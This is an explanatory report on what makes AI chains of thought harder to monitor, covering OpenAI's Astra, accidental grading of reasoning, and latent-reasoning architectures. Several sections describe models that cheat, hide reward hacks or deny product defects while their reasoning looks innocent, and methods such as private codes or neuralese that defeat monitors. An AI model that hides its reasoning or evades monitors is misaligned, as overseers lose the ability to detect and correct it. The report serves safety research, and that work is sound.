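In November 2026, OpenAI published research into which stages of a model's development make its chain of thought (CoT) harder to monitor. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, including Pachocki, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. They used two proxies for monitorability. The first was no-CoT capability, or how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The more it can do this way, the less of its work has to appear in the text. The second was CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. This indicates whether it could change what appears there.

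Different factors affected each proxy. Some architecture changes and lower log-perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT). Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase CoT controllability.

A model that predicts text better can take larger steps, so it can cover more of a problem in one forward pass. An architectural change can have a similar effect by allowing more successive steps within the pass. It is less obvious why model-generated data would help. One possible reason is that people rarely write anything like a reasoning model's chain of thought, whereas text from earlier models contains many examples that a new model can learn to imitate and vary.

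Wang and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect proxies. A model that could solve a problem silently may still tend to write out its reasoning, and a model that can avoid a particular word on request may not be inclined to hide anything. The proxies can also err in the other direction, since a model might control its reasoning poorly when a tester asks it to, but better when it has its own motive. Neither proxy covers what a monitor learns from a model's actions.

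The researchers nevertheless conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale up to more intelligent systems. This is uncomfortable for OpenAI, which treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. It is also convenient in one respect, because the researchers attribute much of the loss to general progress rather than to a choice that OpenAI made and other developers could avoid.

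### Perplexity and the no-CoT time horizon

If better pretraining extends what a model can do without written reasoning, overseers could use log-perplexity as an early warning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) argues that log-perplexity would serve this purpose well, because improvements in perplexity consistently come with greater no-CoT capability in the finished models. In the same post, draganover asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

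Barlark estimates that, without visible reasoning, an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, models will do hour-long tasks this way by 2027. Each equal fall in log-perplexity would multiply the length of these tasks, or the time horizon, by about the same factor. Cotra and Denain found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026, so the horizon could now grow much faster than before.

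A check on 25 open-weight models extended the comparison beyond OpenAI. Its test text was one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

This correlation does not show that log-perplexity is the only cause. Models with lower loss also tend to be larger and newer, and many have more layers. OpenAI's history suggests that other causes matter. The log-perplexity of its models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while no-CoT horizons across the industry doubled about once a year. If OpenAI's models kept up with that trend, most of their gain in those years must have come from something other than better prediction, perhaps from later training that taught them to use what they had already learned.

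Astra is the hardest case for a simple relationship. It appears to be on the trend in OpenAI's published fit, but that fit includes Astra, and an extreme point can pull a fitted line towards itself. Suppose three older models score 1, 2 and 3 points as their loss falls in equal steps, and a new model four steps further on scores 10. A line through the three older models predicts 7, so the new model is 3 points above their trend. A line fitted to all four predicts 9.8, which makes the new model seem almost exactly on trend.

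Draganover therefore repeated the fit without Astra. According to Barlark, Astra was then about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. A standard deviation here is the typical scatter of the earlier models around the line. Gaps this large make it unlikely that Astra follows the earlier trend, but they do not prove that the architecture is responsible. The new models lie at or beyond the edge of the earlier data, where the true relationship may curve upwards, and contamination could have a similar effect.

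The post concludes that stopping the growth of no-CoT capability would probably require stopping improvements in perplexity, but that this would not be enough, because no-CoT capability can also rise for other reasons.

### How well models can control their chains of thought

Deliberate evasion is hard to measure directly. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, current models seem to lack reasons to evade a monitor, and even when testers provide one, they may fail to evade because they are unreliable or because they report honestly. The paper therefore measures whether a model obeys an instruction about its reasoning while it solves a real task. For example, the model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought.

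The CoT-Control test suite contains more than 14,000 tasks. In early 2026, the success rates of more than 13 leading models ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for a Claude model, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they had broken the rule and then broke it again.

OpenAI welcomed these low figures because a model that cannot follow a simple rule about its reasoning would probably have difficulty disguising a plan there. Controllability was higher in larger models, but it fell with longer reasoning and with more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, which had driven OpenAI's progress until then, therefore seemed to make the chain of thought harder for a model to manipulate.

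Longer chains break the rule more often partly because they contain more tokens. If every token had a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, a chain of 100 tokens would comply about 90% of the time and a chain of 1,000 tokens only about 37%. A model that writes less will therefore look more controllable even if it has no more control over each word, so a fair comparison uses chains of similar length.

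Even among chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, OpenAI measured much higher controllability for Astra (60.9%) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (16.1%) or GPT-5.5 Thinking (1.7%). Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, although the earlier results suggested it would fall.

Astra's score of 60.9% is high enough that an overseer can no longer assume the model is unable to shape what the monitor reads. The score does not show that Astra can hide any reasoning it likes, however. Leaving out a word is much easier than carrying out a long calculation while appearing to write about something else, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide a calculation this way. Astra's control is also uneven, because it did not become more monitorable when testers asked it to.

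Older models can also have high controllability. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) found in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still scored higher on CoT-Control than all current models. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed Gemini 3.1 Pro's high controllability when it came out because CoT-Control did not exist yet, which shows that a developer can lose the protection of low controllability without knowing it.

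### The dispute over Astra's decline

The argument about why Astra is harder to monitor began shortly before OpenAI released the model. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who found it extremely concerning that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Pachocki responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW. He worried that other developers would give up on readable reasoning because they believed OpenAI already had.

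OpenAI's preferred explanation for the decline is general capability. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) likewise notes that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without verbalized reasoning. The link between perplexity and no-CoT capability supports this explanation, as does Astra's tendency to write less on the same tasks.

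Capability explains the growth in no-CoT capability well, although Astra seems to exceed even the trend set by earlier models. But it explains controllability poorly. GPT-5.2 was a strong model and scored 0.2%, while weaker Gemini models scored higher than OpenAI's. If control over the chain of thought came mainly from intelligence, it should differ less between developers whose models are about equally good.

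Architecture could account for some of the unexplained no-CoT capability. Recurrent depth, meaning extra passes through the layers, adds successive steps that the model does not write down, and OpenAI's lifecycle study lists some architectural changes as a cause of better no-CoT reasoning. OpenAI says that Astra uses recurrent depth sparingly and that the effect on monitorability was small. The study and this claim could both be right, since a technique with a clear effect in an experiment can have a small effect when a product uses less of it. Outsiders cannot check the claim without a version of Astra that lacks the repeated layers. Recurrent depth also does not obviously explain why the model became so much better at following rules about its own reasoning.

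The training data is a more natural explanation for that. According to the lifecycle study, model-generated data can raise controllability. Recent internet text also contains a lot of discussion of how AI companies read chains of thought, so a new model may have learned that somebody is likely to be reading its chain of thought. OpenAI has not published a figure for how much either contributed to Astra.

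Unintended training pressure is the remaining possible explanation. OpenAI tries not to score chains of thought in training, but has done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that automated graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and notes similar accidents at Anthropic. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability from its accidents, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. The accidents did not affect GPT-5.5.

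Google measured the effect of such pressure, when it is strong enough, in a small training run described in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. The share of reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the graders could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

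Training can also affect the chain of thought when nobody grades it. Pachocki points out that modern reasoning models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, and what the model learns there about careful wording may carry over to its reasoning. This could explain why reinforcement learning reduced controllability in earlier models, which mostly solved self-contained problems, but increased it in Astra. This hypothesis fits the timing better than an explanation based on general capability.

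Astra's decline probably has several causes: pretraining and perhaps recurrent depth increased its no-CoT capability, and data and reinforcement learning increased its controllability. Some of these effects would be easier for a developer to undo than others. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. Reversing the growth in no-CoT capability would mean giving up some of what the model learned in pretraining. The alternative is to find ways to oversee that capability that do not depend on the text.

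## How training keeps or loses readable reasoning

The rise in controllability probably came from training, which a developer can change, so OpenAI can hope to reverse it. Two developers could train the same network and, within the limits of its architecture, get chains of thought that differ greatly in what an overseer can learn from them.

### Why outcome-based training can leave reasoning candid

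Suppose a coding model attempts a task 16 times, and five of the programs pass the tests. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the test results, but it makes the whole text of those five attempts more likely, including the reasoning, and the text of the other 11 less likely. If one of the five passed because the model tampered with the tests, and the model had openly planned this in its reasoning, training reinforces both the tampering and the open planning.

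OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares this to people being able to think in private without punishment for "thought crimes". Training also in effect searches for the chains of thought that most help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the reasoning that remains is likely to be reasoning the model uses.

Outcome rewards do not favour complete reasoning, however. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that training shapes the chain of thought to help the model produce a good output, while a monitor uses it to predict something about that output, such as whether it is safe. A sentence explaining why an agent opened a particular file might help the monitor a great deal without improving the agent's score, in which case training does nothing to preserve it.

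### Rewards on the reasoning itself

A developer may reward a model for reasoning that takes valid steps, keeps to a certain style or avoids offensive language. But the model can often earn such a reward in more than one way. If a grader penalises any chain of thought that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Training against a monitor can therefore teach models to keep misbehaving while their reasoning looks innocent.

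This pressure may also come from users. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show users the chain of thought, so that more people could report problems. They decided not to recommend for or against this, because making the reasoning public could create legal and reputational pressure to train it to look safe.

Developers use length penalties for a more ordinary reason, which is that every token takes computing time. A model can most easily drop the steps it no longer needs, but a reader may still need them. In the baker problem, a model trained with a length penalty might shorten its three lines to "32 / 4 = 8", leaving the overseer to work out where the 32 came from.

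Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a reward that favoured short chains of thought. A second model then rated the chains from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and legibility (whether a person could follow them without help). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. The loss was modest, but it was still growing when training stopped.

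### Pressure that arrives through the output

Hiding the chain of thought from the graders does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding only the output can obscure the reasoning. The first resembles the carry-over that Pachocki described. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that has learned to make its answers look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too.

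The second effect arises because each token depends on the ones before it, so a chain of thought that sounds safe makes a safe-sounding answer more likely. When a grader rewards that answer, training reinforces everything that led to it, including the harmless tone of a chain the grader never saw. The paper proposes a remedy for each effect and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training gives.

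Human raters can create a similar pressure. Korbak and colleagues note that seeing the chain of thought while comparing answers may affect raters' preferences. A reward model trained on those preferences can then influence later training even when no grader reads the reasoning.

Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning. This routine setting may affect whether the model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, trained open models in a coding environment with known loopholes, and the models learned to use the loopholes despite being told not to. The reasoning was faithful in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one. One possible reason is that the original model would rarely have written an open plan to cheat, so the penalty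 discouraged such plans. With only two runs to compare, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Selection and inheritance across models

A developer can put pressure on reasoning without rewarding or penalising it. Suppose 100 of a company's training tasks contain a loophole, and the model exploits all of them but mentions this in its reasoning in only 80. Staff read the reasoning and repair those 80 tasks. The next model then trains on tasks in which the only remaining loopholes are the 20 that the previous model exploited without mentioning it. If this continues over several generations, successful cheating will increasingly go unmentioned in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs.

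The company can hardly leave the loopholes open, but it can control how directly it acts on what it reads. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes separating the process into three parts. The company uses monitoring and audits as a final test and does not train on them. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small evaluation that reproduces it, to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. This separation weakens the pressure but cannot remove it, because the company still relies on its monitoring to find the problems it fixes.

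Anthropic has since introduced a classifier to detect misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the company modified the classifier so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

The effects of past training pressure on reasoning can also reach new models through training data. Early in its training, Claude Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this line back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that puts no such pressure on the chain of thought today may therefore still pass on habits from models that were trained under it.

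### Drift away from ordinary language

A model learns the ordinary use of words in pretraining, but an outcome reward does nothing to preserve that use, because a correct program earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was clear or garbled.

Early signs of drift were mild. A reader's comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* pointed out that an OpenAI model had begun to drop common words, as in "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The missing words are easy to fill in, but *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions passages in GPT-5's reasoning that are illegible. Even so, it concludes overall that models still mostly reason in an understandable way where it matters.

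Odd wording in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily carry hidden meaning. Anthropic ran a paraphrasing test like the one from 2023 on Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning about mathematics problems, and the model solved the problems just as well with the paraphrased reasoning. The test covered only mathematics, where there is little incentive to hide anything.

### Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning

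Anthropic aims not to train on chains of thought, but has repeatedly done so by mistake. In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, to tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and to a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Filters with access to the chain of thought had also screened some of the transcripts used for fine-tuning.

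Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in a very small number of episodes near the end of Claude Opus 4.6's training. In the other, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff were unsure whether to avoid this.

In August, Anthropic revised its estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new figures in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026): 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and under 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new count includes only episodes that the company then trained on. Mowshowitz treats all the figures as lower bounds because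 Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, then found more.

It is hard to tell whether the exposure did harm. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a second task without a monitor noticing, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than those models, so the error may not account for the increase. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed that the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability, although it saw no increase in unfaithful reasoning.

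In an appendix to Redwood Research's post, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the accidents are the main problem. He guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, mostly because Anthropic's models do not clearly distinguish the space for thinking from the answer and sometimes think in the answer. Rewards on answers would then shape the thinking directly. If he is right, fixing every technical error would still leave most of the pressure on the thinking.

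Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the large error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. With 8% of episodes exposed, the chance that 100 random samples include no exposed episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would miss an error that affects one episode in 10,000 about 99% of the time. An automated test could check more episodes by changing only the reasoning in each one and checking whether the reward changes.

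### When reinforcement learning improves monitorability

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more useful to monitors without anyone aiming for this. Earlier work found this improvement early in training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested how general it is by training two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and mixtures of these. The models were rewarded only for correct answers and the required format.

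To measure monitorability, they mainly planted hints in questions and had another model read the chains of thought. The score is

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of the relevant cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. The table gives the average change in the score for the two models on science, code and general knowledge.

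| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat overstated, because they compare the starting model with the best of several later versions, which can score higher by chance alone. The averages also hide some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science reduced its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code and in a sandbagging test.

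Instruction-following data, which teaches a model to satisfy explicit constraints, seemed to help even when it came late. Qwen3-4B peaked at a score of 0.54 after training on the other three domains, and at 0.64 after 600 steps on those domains followed by 600 steps of instruction following. The smaller model's peaks were 0.42 and 0.57. The two-stage runs were longer, which may explain part of the difference. Instruction following alone gave the smaller model a peak of only 0.39, so variety in the data mattered as well. The tests did not measure whether this training also makes models better at obeying instructions about their own chains of thought, which would be an unwelcome side effect.

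The correlation between capability and monitorability was positive for some domains and models and negative for others. Training on hard mathematics problems, which the smaller model solved at most half the time, gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easier problems. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model found too few correct solutions to develop consistent ways of reasoning.

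They also found that allowing longer responses in training lowered the average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. This may be consistent with the damage from length penalties, because the two studies changed different things. A limit may discourage rambling and still leave room for every important step, whereas a reward for brevity continues to favor shorter responses after the rambling is gone. The studies also used different measures, and a short chain of reasoning can include a clear mention of a hint but omit half of the calculation.

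Monitorability rose as the models' responses became less varied and as both their reasoning and their answers attended more to the question. It tended to fall when the answer attended more to the reasoning. This is another reason for caution, because a model that attends closely to the question will probably mention a hint planted there, even if its reasoning has little to do with its answer. Xiong and colleagues checked this by altering the conclusion of a chain of reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the hint tests on most tasks, but for the smaller model they agreed much less consistently outside mathematics.

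### Rewarding chains that carry information

If monitorability depends on training, a developer could train for it directly, for example by rewarding a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly from its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts produced limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal gives little information about how the reasoning should change. Developers also cannot write a reward for every kind of misbehaviour they may later want to detect.

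Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable. The quantity they want to increase is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, a chain of thought Z and an output O, it is

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

where H measures uncertainty. Suppose that, from the prompt alone, an agent is equally likely to repair a program or tamper with its tests. That is one bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought raises the probability of one outcome to 90%, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain carries 0.53 bits of information about what the agent will do.

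In training, the model answers each prompt several times. For each attempt, the researchers calculate how probable its output is after its own chain, and how probable the same output would be, on average, after all the chains written for that prompt:

reward = [ln p(output after its own chain) − ln(average p(output after each chain))] / length of output

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and after one similar chain, but 0.2 after two others. The average is 0.5, and the reward, before dividing by length, is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If all four chains were so vague that the output had a probability of 0.5 after each, the reward would be ln 1 = 0.

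A model could earn this reward with a private code. It might write "sunny" before tampering with tests and "cloudy" before an honest repair, which would make its outputs predictable to itself and to nobody else. The full objective therefore includes a limit:

maximise R(new model), subject to D(new model, original model) ≤ ε

R is the reward averaged over the least informative 75% of chains, so the model cannot raise it only by improving chains that are already clear. D is a chi-squared divergence that measures how much the probabilities of the outputs following a given chain have changed. The original model did not tamper with tests after writing "sunny", so giving the word that meaning increases D, which cannot exceed a small limit, ε. This limit makes a private code harder to develop but does not rule it out.

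Three of the four researchers had already used mutual information as one of several rewards during ordinary reinforcement learning, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). The new work uses it in a separate training stage, with no monitor for the model to learn to evade. The researchers tried this stage on models they had deliberately made harder to monitor.

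One was the GPT-OSS-120B model trained with the length penalty. The third column of scores below is calculated from the share of the loss that the new stage recovered, which was 56% on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and 24% on AIME (competition mathematics).

| Test | Score before the length penalty | Score after it | Score after the repair | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
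| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 73% |

The model regained some of the missing reasoning, but its chain of thought did not return to its original length. After adjusting for length, the model's control over its chain of thought on GPQA did not meaningfully increase. This matters because a training method that restored reasoning but also increased that control would help overseers less.

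The next model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned under pressure from a monitor to cheat on programming tasks without showing it.

| Model | Cheats | Solves the task properly | Monitor's recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

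The repair with the limit cut undetected cheating from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. The version without the limit cheated least, but in most attempts it neither cheated nor solved the task, and the monitor flagged a fifth of its honest work. The version with the limit was better, but it still hid more than half of its remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from the model more often writing reasoning that led to correct code, rather than from it disclosing the same cheating as before.

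For the last of these tests, the researchers reproduced a version of GPT-OSS-120B that worked in customer support and had learned to conceal product defects. Its training documents described a monitor and the threat of shutdown but contained no examples of disguised reasoning, so training on descriptions of oversight was enough to make its reasoning less open. After the repair, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of conversations about defective products, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

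The method also helped an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors predicted from partial chains whether the final response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, from 61–68% to 66–75%. In another experiment, with an undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, the method lengthened the average chain from 71 sentences to 115, but the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 42% to 46%, well within the margin of error.

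Anwar and colleagues have yet to show that the gains survive further training or pressure to evade monitors, or that they extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The objective also fully rewards a chain of thought that predicts the output perfectly but conceals the motive, and more testing would not fix this. For example, an agent that writes "payment 17 matches its invoice, so I will approve it" tells a monitor what it will do, and it would earn the full reward even if it approved the payment because the payment was fraudulent.

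### The dilemma over process supervision

Process supervision means rewarding the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. It could help with the many important tasks, such as giving strategic advice, that have no reliable checker for the final answer, because a grader may still recognise a bad argument. Korbak and colleagues think that shaping the reasoning in this way might substantially improve alignment, and that an unconditional promise never to shape the chain of thought could rule out valuable safety work.

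The drawback of process supervision is that the reasoning it trains can no longer serve as independent evidence. Suppose a model plans misbehaviour in 10% of its runs, and the plan is visible in its reasoning in 80% of those. A reader who catches every visible plan finds misbehaviour in 8% of all runs and misses it in 2%. Process supervision then reduces planned misbehaviour to 4% of runs, but only 20% of the plans are now visible. The reader finds misbehaviour in 0.8% of runs and misses it in 3.2%. Planned misbehaviour has fallen by a factor of 2.5, but the developer sees a tenfold fall, and more misbehaviour goes unnoticed than before.

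The trade would be worth making if planned misbehaviour fell to 0.5% of runs, because less misbehaviour would then go undetected than with the original model, even if the reasoning revealed nothing. The developer cannot tell these cases apart by reading the reasoning, because the training has changed what the reasoning reveals, and so needs other evidence, such as actions in realistic tests or an unsupervised version of the model for comparison.

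### What training can and cannot change

Redwood Research expects training on the chain of thought mainly to make a model less likely to write down thoughts it could have kept internal, and to do little to improve its ability to reason without writing. Anthropic relies on a similar distinction. It has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete account, but thinks that when Mythos Preview leaves something out of its text, the model probably also loses the benefit of reasoning about it at length.

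The oversight advantage of capability that comes from written reasoning therefore depends partly on the model's design and partly on how carefully the developer trains it. An overseer can calculate opaque serial depth from the design alone, but to judge whether the reasoning is still candid, they would need to know what every grader saw during training, across several generations of models.

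## Architectures that hide or expose more of the reasoning

An ordinary transformer can reason for longer only by writing more text, so its opaque serial depth stays low however long it works on a problem. Several newer architectures break this link by letting a model do much more computation before it writes its next word. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and they often call the internal vectors that carry it "neuralese".

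### Feeding internal vectors back into the model

In an ordinary model, only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom one. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that skips the token. While the model is reasoning, the top layer's vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, becomes the next input to the bottom layer. The model can repeat this many times before it starts writing words again.

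In the baker problem, an ordinary model would write "72" and continue from there. A Coconut model could instead pass on a vector that stands for 72, for several possible figures at once, or for something that can't be put into words. An overseer who saved the vector would have a long list of numbers and no obvious way to tell which of these it stood for.

Training makes such vectors harder to read than words. It works backwards from a network's errors through the calculations that led to them, adjusting the weights along the way. In an ordinary model, this process stops wherever the program picked a token, but in Coconut it continues through the reasoning vectors. Training can therefore shape them into whatever numbers most help the next pass. Sheffield and colleagues consider this an especially likely way for a model's reasoning to become hard to monitor.

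If the imaginary 100-layer model runs through its layers 1,000 times without writing a token, it takes as many successive steps as an ordinary 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens.

A hidden channel can also run alongside ordinary text. In the full-bandwidth transformer, which appeared in August 2026, the model receives each new token together with the top layer's vector from the previous pass. An overseer still sees a chain of thought, but an entire calculation can run through the vectors without depending on the words. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the depth of such a calculation as if there were no text. According to Raschka, this design led a 1-billion-parameter model to write shorter chains on competition mathematics without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after instruction training, and the experiment did not test whether adding ordinary layers would also shorten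 the chains.

Another 2026 method, abstract chain of thought, trains a model to reason with a set of new tokens that have no meaning in any human language. A reader may then learn nothing from the chain of thought, even if it is long and fully recorded.

### Running the same layers again

Looping, or recurrent depth, adds computation inside each forward pass. The idea of reusing layers in a transformer dates from 2018. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues applied it to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Each token passes once through the first two layers, then through the middle four as many times as the operator chooses, then once through the last two. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, and with 64 loops it passes through 260.

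Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that the finished model could run with different numbers of loops. An operator can set the number or let the model stop when another loop barely changes its probabilities for the next token. Raschka notes that performance on a simple text-completion test levelled off after about eight loops, while performance on mathematics and programming continued to improve.

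A looped model still writes one token at a time and can produce a chain of thought. The loops add sequential steps to the processing of each token, but they do not carry a growing internal state from one token to the next, as Coconut does. The model can therefore still take only a limited number of steps without writing them down, though the limit is higher than it would be without loops. The table compares the designs on 1,000 successive squarings, assuming that the whole stack of layers repeats and that each squaring takes one layer.

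| Design with 100 layers | Successive steps without writing | Intermediate results the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 9 |
| Looped twice | 200 | 4 |
| Looped fifty times | 5,000 | 0 |
| Vectors fed back for 1,000 rounds | 100,000 | 0 |

With two loops, an overseer loses more than half of the intermediate results but can still follow the calculation in outline. With fifty, the model can give the answer without writing out any intermediate results.

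In some designs, the number of loops varies by token, and a small trained component determines when to stop. An overseer could record how many loops each token received, but this wouldn't reveal what the model was computing in them.

### What another loop is worth

Raschka describes a study from June 2025 that measured memory and reasoning separately. In it, looping, or repeating a model's layers, left the amount of stored information almost unchanged but improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems. The gain therefore came from neither of the two usual sources, more stored knowledge or more written reasoning. Looping lets the model reason further with what it knows before it writes anything.

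How far developers will take this depends partly on cost. Kahn's Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (2026) reported that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Comparisons at equal computing power do not show savings close to that size. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, which Raschka points out takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers. The design mainly saves memory, because the computer stores only half as many layers.

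Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the repetition buys. They trained 116 small models that all did 20 layers' worth of work per token. Some had 20 separate layers, and others repeated a smaller block two, four or eight times. The results fit a simple rule:

effective size = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_loop is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. The exponent would be 1 if repeating a layer helped as much as adding a new one, and 0 if repeating it added nothing. At 0.46, running a block four times is equivalent to giving it 1.9 times as many parameters. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion.

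If the rule held at fifty loops, far beyond the range that Schwethelm and colleagues tested, the repeated block would use fifty times the computation but predict only as well as a block about six times its size. Each loop still counts in full for oversight, because fifty loops give fifty times as many successive steps in the block.

*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, reported a more favourable result. Its models run the middle half of their layers twice, which turns 100 layers into 150 successive steps. They needed 6.8 to 18.0% less training computation than ordinary models to predict text equally well, with the largest benefit on programming tests. Schwethelm and colleagues had offset the extra computation from looping by using fewer parameters, whereas *SMELT* used a mixture-of-experts design and, as Raschka explains, made each layer narrower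 and added experts to restore the total number of parameters. A small amount of looping can therefore save computation overall if the developer redesigns the rest of the network around it.

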